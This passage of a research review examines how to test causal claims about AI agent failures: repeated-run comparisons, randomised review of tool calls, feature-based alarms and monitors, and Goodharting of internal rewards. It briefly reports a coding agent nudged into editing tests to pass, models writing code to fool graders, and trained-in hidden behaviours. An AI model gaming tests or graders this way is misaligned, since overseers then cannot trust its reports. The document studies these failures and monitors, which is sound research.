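### Comparing repeated runs

Two recent studies draw causal conclusions about agents from their behaviour, without looking at features. Lee does this without intervening, by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task, 515 had both successes and failures across three runs.

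For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. A run's adherence is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the list, divided by the number that appear in either. If a run uses four tools and three of them are among the five on the list, its adherence is 3/6, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077).

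Lee concludes that drifting from the usual tools causes failure, because the runs differ only in random sampling. But an early event in a run, such as misreading a file, could lead the agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference like this is possible.

The timing fits this alternative well. The gap was 0.012 halfway through the runs, 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Most of it appears in the last quarter, when many failed runs may already be unrecoverable. A failed run that never reaches the final tool, such as the one that saves the finished file, also gets a lower score because it didn't finish. Lee interprets the gaps as gradual drift that becomes detectable at three quarters, but the gap there is barely larger than at halfway, even though only the later one passes the 5% threshold.

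In the study's projection, restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at 75% completion would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. But no run was restarted, and the projection assumes that adherence causes success, which is the claim in question. A monitor also can't tell that a run is 75% complete until the run has ended. Lee proposes branching runs at 75% completion and guiding one branch back towards the usual tools, which would settle whether adherence causes success.

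Researchers can use the same comparison to choose which features to test, but it can't replace the test.

### Randomising the intervention

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, went further by intervening at random. They studied customer-service agents on 228 simulated retail tasks, with ten runs per task for each agent. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the software chose at random, with equal probability, whether to run it directly or have a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, review it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

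Because the coin ignores everything about the run, reviewed and unreviewed calls are alike on average before the coin toss. In its simplest form, the estimated effect of review on some type of call is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{A_t Y_t}{0.5} - \frac{(1-A_t)\,Y_t}{0.5}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of such calls, $A_t$ is 1 if the software sent call $t$ for review and 0 otherwise, and $Y_t$ is 1 if that episode ended in success. The full method also uses predicted outcomes to reduce noise.

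For an agent running on GPT-5 nano, review improved the final success rate when the agent was about to cancel an order or change its items, but the effect for payment changes was uncertain. Sawarni and colleagues then used the same 2,280 runs to predict the effect of nine fixed policies, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else. They checked each prediction with 456 new episodes. The predictions and the new episodes both showed a benefit for all nine policies, and the measured benefit fell within the predicted interval for eight of them.

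Averages can hide an effect, as on a second benchmark, where agents operate a simulated phone. Reviewing calls about time and calculations raised the score by only 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. But reviewing calls to one tool in that group, which builds timestamps, raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). The study compared 49 groups of calls on this benchmark without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so two or three intervals could exclude zero by chance even if review never helped. The authors recommend a separate trial to confirm such findings.

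The same intervention can also have different effects at different times. In a third experiment, a coding agent that had failed a test received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful note raised the share of episodes with a violation by 3.3 percentage points when given after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when given with only one attempt left. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the two effects differ.

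Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of repeated runs, but it is evidence about the effect of the review. If reviewing cancellations helps, the agent's cancellation calls may have been wrong, or the reviewer may have fixed an earlier mistake. The agents were also small models. Sawarni and colleagues note that their predictions for policies depend on assumptions about how effects vary with the agent's history.

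Researchers could apply the same design to a feature by tossing a coin each time it fires and suppressing it on heads. This would estimate the effect of suppressing one firing when half of the later firings are also suppressed, but it would provide much less evidence about suppressing all of them. If the feature fires at ten steps in every episode, only 1 episode in 1,024 will have every firing suppressed, so 2,280 episodes would include about two. Researchers would otherwise have to rely on a model of how the effects combine, which could easily be wrong if the firings are redundant. For example, if any one of the ten firings is enough to cause failure, suppressing half of them would not prevent it.

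A simpler version is to choose the treatment at random once, when the feature first fires, and keep it until the end of the episode.

### When the environment can't be restored

Randomly choosing whether to ablate the feature when it first fires also works on live websites and other environments whose state researchers can't save. Ablation changes nothing until the feature fires, so the edited and unedited runs are alike on average up to that point without any copying. Researchers can add a third group for the random-feature edit and should assign the treatments evenly within each task. If the feature fires in 40% of episodes, researchers need about 465 episodes to get 62 runs in each of the three groups.

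In this version, each episode has only one outcome, so researchers can compare the groups' success rates but can't tell which edited successes would otherwise have been failures. If the edit fixes about as many episodes as it breaks, the feature will appear to have no effect. To measure the fix rate and the break rate separately, researchers have to restart episodes from saved states.

Another option is to rebuild the state by repeating the agent's earlier actions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) inserts steps from earlier successful or failed runs into new ones and runs every tool call again, so that the agent sees the environment as it is now. The experiment uses tasks that the agent solves between 20% and 80% of the time, so the inserted steps can either raise or lower the success rate. On a live website, however, prices and stock may have changed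 since the first run, and repeating an action could place a second order or send a second email. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes tools with such side effects and uses simulated tools.

Researchers can also replay stored copies of the pages. This works until the edited agent requests a page that the original never visited, which is most likely when the edit has a large effect. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in a failed run and reruns all the later steps. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it predicts those steps when it cannot execute them. A rescue in a predicted run is weaker evidence than a rescue in a real one, because it depends on the prediction being right.

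The easiest test to run uses recorded transcripts, so it needs no environment. Researchers suppress the feature at the steps where it fired and measure how the probabilities of the agent's next outputs change. A change doesn't show that the episode would have ended differently. But a feature can affect the outcome only through what the agent writes and does, so suppressing it can't change the result if those probabilities stay the same at every step. The measurement has to be precise because small changes add up over an episode, as small break rates do.

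## When is a correlate of failure good enough?

A correlate of failure is good enough for an alarm, which only has to pick out the runs that are likely to fail. For a repair, changing the feature must also change the outcome. An explanation needs both the correlation and this effect, and must also trace the path from whatever activates the feature to the action that goes wrong.

A feature that detects failures well may be little help in fixing or explaining them. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, feature 17,491 in GPT-2 small would have made a good alarm, but ablating it repaired almost nothing and its label pointed to the wrong cause.

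### Alarms

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents MIND, an alarm for robot failures. The researchers gave an SAE feature a name, such as "the gripper will close next", only if the name was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired. At each step, MIND records which named features are on, what fraction of the recent past each has been on, and how often each has switched. A simple classifier turns these numbers into a score, and the alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

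The table compares MIND with a similar monitor that reads the full activations. Each cell gives the AUC, then the share of successful episodes that set off a false alarm.

| | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
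| π0.5, physical robot, stove task | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, cup task | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

In simulation with π0.5, MIND raised about three false alarms in 88 successful episodes, compared with about five for the other monitor. The paper emphasises that MIND halved the false alarms, but the difference is only about two episodes. The two monitors are about equally accurate, much as the raw vector and the SAE features were in GPT-2 small.

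MIND responds to more than the length of an episode. For π0.5 in simulation, its alarm came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 158 steps for a rule that waits until an episode has outlasted 95% of successful ones. On the physical robot, the confidence intervals for both monitors in the table include chance performance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect.

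An alarm's usefulness also depends on how often the robot fails. The researchers moved objects around in the simulator until π0.5 failed 30% of the time. MIND caught 99% of the failures, and at that failure rate about 93% of its alarms would be right. If the robot failed only once in 100 attempts, about 25% of MIND's alarms would be right.

The π0.5 features also show why a feature that works well as an alarm can work badly as a repair. One feature reliably fires when the arm is about to move in a particular direction. Holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while doing the same to random features gave a share of 48%. In OpenVLA, by contrast, holding a feature high moved the arm the way the feature's name predicted for 12 of 14 movements. Nothing in the recorded activity indicated that the two models would react in opposite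 ways. This doesn't matter for an alarm, which only reads the features and doesn't change them.

### What a monitor's own ablation can show

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor for text agents, tested on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each step, the monitor averages the model's activations over the last 32 tokens and converts them into SAE features. One probe then estimates whether the step needs a tool, and another rates how risky the next tool call is. The monitor can raise an alert when the step seems to need a tool but the agent doesn't call one.

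The first of these probes was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the raw activations did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE anyway, because it lets a person inspect the features behind an alert.

In recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the monitor flagged about three-quarters of these failures. However, on the test data the monitor also misclassified 23% of the steps that needed no tool as needing one. If that rate is the same on steps where the agent correctly calls no tool, a little over 40% of the alerts would be false.

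Tatsat and Shater also ran an ablation, but it differs from the ablations in earlier sections. They removed features from the monitor's input and ran the monitor again, while the agent's model received no edit at all. The probe estimates the chance that a step needs a tool as

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature activations, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the sum inside the brackets by exactly $-w_i z_i$. Anyone with the probe's weights could calculate the result without running the language model again.

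Removing the ten highest-ranked features reversed the monitor's decision on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 features reversed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. This suggests that the GPT-OSS monitor relies on fewer features, although ten steps per model is a very small test. The test also doesn't show what makes the agent call a tool, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge. They say that testing causal control would require intervening while the model generates its output.

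### When a correlate becomes a target

If a feature is associated with success, an agent could choose the actions that activate it most. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this with Octo, a robot model that produces a short sequence of movements at a time. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. The researchers built a reward from SAE features that had been associated with success in a small pilot. The robot then carried out whichever of several candidate sequences had the highest reward.

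The method found sequences with much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. It succeeded in all four with the unmodified Octo and in three with the researchers' own sampler. Choosing sequences at random, or by a reward made from random features, also gave one success in four.

Four episodes are too few to support a strong conclusion, since a gap as large as the one between three successes and one would appear by chance about half the time. The unmodified robot succeeded in every episode, so no method could have beaten it. Random choices did equally badly, so the way the robot switched between candidates may have hurt performance regardless of the reward. Still, the study shows that a feature-based reward can increase a lot without visibly improving task performance.

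Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested one probe in several roles in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project with far more data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on puzzles that require combining a few numbers to reach a target, which is not an agent task. The probe used the model's activations at the end of its reasoning to predict whether the model's next answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.98.

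| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of 16 answers | Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0% |
| Steering along the probe's direction | No clear difference from a random direction |
| Rewarding high probe scores in training | Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points |

Picking from finished answers leaves the model unchanged, so the association the probe learned still holds. Training changes the model, and Yeung and Ramaswamy found that the model learned to imitate stylistic features that had correlated with correct answers. Octo's weights stayed the same, but each choice of movement changed what the robot saw next. After a few choices, the robot may have reached situations where nobody had measured the association.

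Signals from outside the model have the same problem. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots on a drawer task with reward models that judge progress from images. The robots succeeded more often, but they also failed more often by acting on the wrong object. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success at least as much and didn't change how often those failures occurred.

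Correlates can sometimes make useful targets. The SOUL method weakened failure features through training, and both of its robots succeeded more often. But the researchers had to count successful episodes to know the robots had improved, because the features might also have weakened in a robot that was getting worse.

A failure can be repaired without being fully explained. Aghzal and colleagues fixed most of their web agent's invalid actions by steering, although they couldn't identify the components responsible. Developers can also leave the feature unchanged and use it as an alarm that prompts a restart or a check by a person. They then need to test whether the restart or check improves the outcome.

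### Explanations

Reading a model's features may not help predict what would change its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Would this change your answer?*, using a method called CHIVE. One model searches another's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find out which edits change that behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names evidently caused the error, since Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

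Karvonen and colleagues turned experiments like this into claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the chance that each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also make up to five requests to one of these tools:

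- an SAE, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their labels
- a natural-language autoencoder, which described the activations in prose
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

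The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but both were normally visible in the transcript already. The outputs rarely connected the two. Among true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Claude had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near each other, and failure-mode features present the same difficulty.

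People often defend such tools by saying that they suggest causes for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the autoencoder had done this. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. The cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that researchers should ask whether they could have guessed the cause from the transcript before crediting a feature with the discovery.

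CHIVE has important limits as evidence about failure-mode features. More than 90% of its prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations. The tools could only read activations, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment Claude was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against ablation. The tools may also have missed causal information in the activations.

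In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that the behaviours were mostly simple. Anthropic uses these tools on more sophisticated behaviours, such as a model writing code to fool its grader, and models may represent these more clearly. The same kinds of tools had helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but say causal claims based on their outputs should count only as "suggestive evidence".

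MIND shows a similar gap between detecting a failure and explaining it. After an alarm, a language model writes a short diagnosis from the record of named features. For OpenVLA, the model identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, and a fixed rule applied to the same record did so in 16. The model's statements usually matched the record, but the record didn't include the task stages needed to tell many failures apart.

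Even a successful prompt edit only partly explains a failure. Renaming the parameters showed that their names caused Gemma's mistake, but not how the names affected its computation. To learn how, a researcher would have to find activations that change with the names and show that editing only those activations corrects the answer.

### Does an alarm need a cause as well?

Knowing which features help cause a failure could make an alarm more reliable when conditions change. An alarm based on "keys" would be useless for a new set of prompts that never mention them, and the web agent's probe became much less accurate when the prompt format changed. A feature that helps cause a failure should still predict it in a new format, unless the format changes how the feature is activated or used.

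An association can easily weaken on new data, as it did for Tatsat and Shater's risk probe. On its original data, the probe classified 90.3% of GPT-OSS's tool calls correctly, though always answering "low risk" would have been right 88.8% of the time. On a second benchmark, its ratings matched the assigned risk level only 46.6% of the time. In one episode about trading shares, it rated a request to read account information as high risk. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because Tatsat and Shater had to fit the new tools into their old risk categories.

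But causal effects can also change, as they did when Munigety reworded the prompts for GPT-2 small. A feature that tracks a symptom may detect failures more reliably than one that tracks a cause. For example, a feature that responds to repeated errors could detect failures with many different causes, including new ones.

Rechecking an alarm regularly may therefore take less work than finding a cause. Suppose an alarm has caught 90% of failures so far. A developer collects 25 new failures and treats 19 or fewer catches as a sign that the alarm has got worse. This test would detect a fall to 70% about 80% of the time, and would give a false warning about 3% of the time if the rate were still 90%. If the agent fails 20% of its episodes, collecting 25 failures takes about 125 episodes, compared with 1,020 runs for the causal test in the previous section. The developer also doesn't need to restore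 saved states or have access to the model's later layers.

Rechecking works less well when failures are rare or very harmful. An agent that fails once in 100 episodes would take about 2,500 episodes to produce 25 failures, and the alarm might miss serious ones in the meantime. A rescue test would need even more failures. An induction test can start from successful episodes, which are plentiful. Researchers could therefore use a simulator to check whether raising the feature still produces the failure, without waiting for failures to occur on their own.
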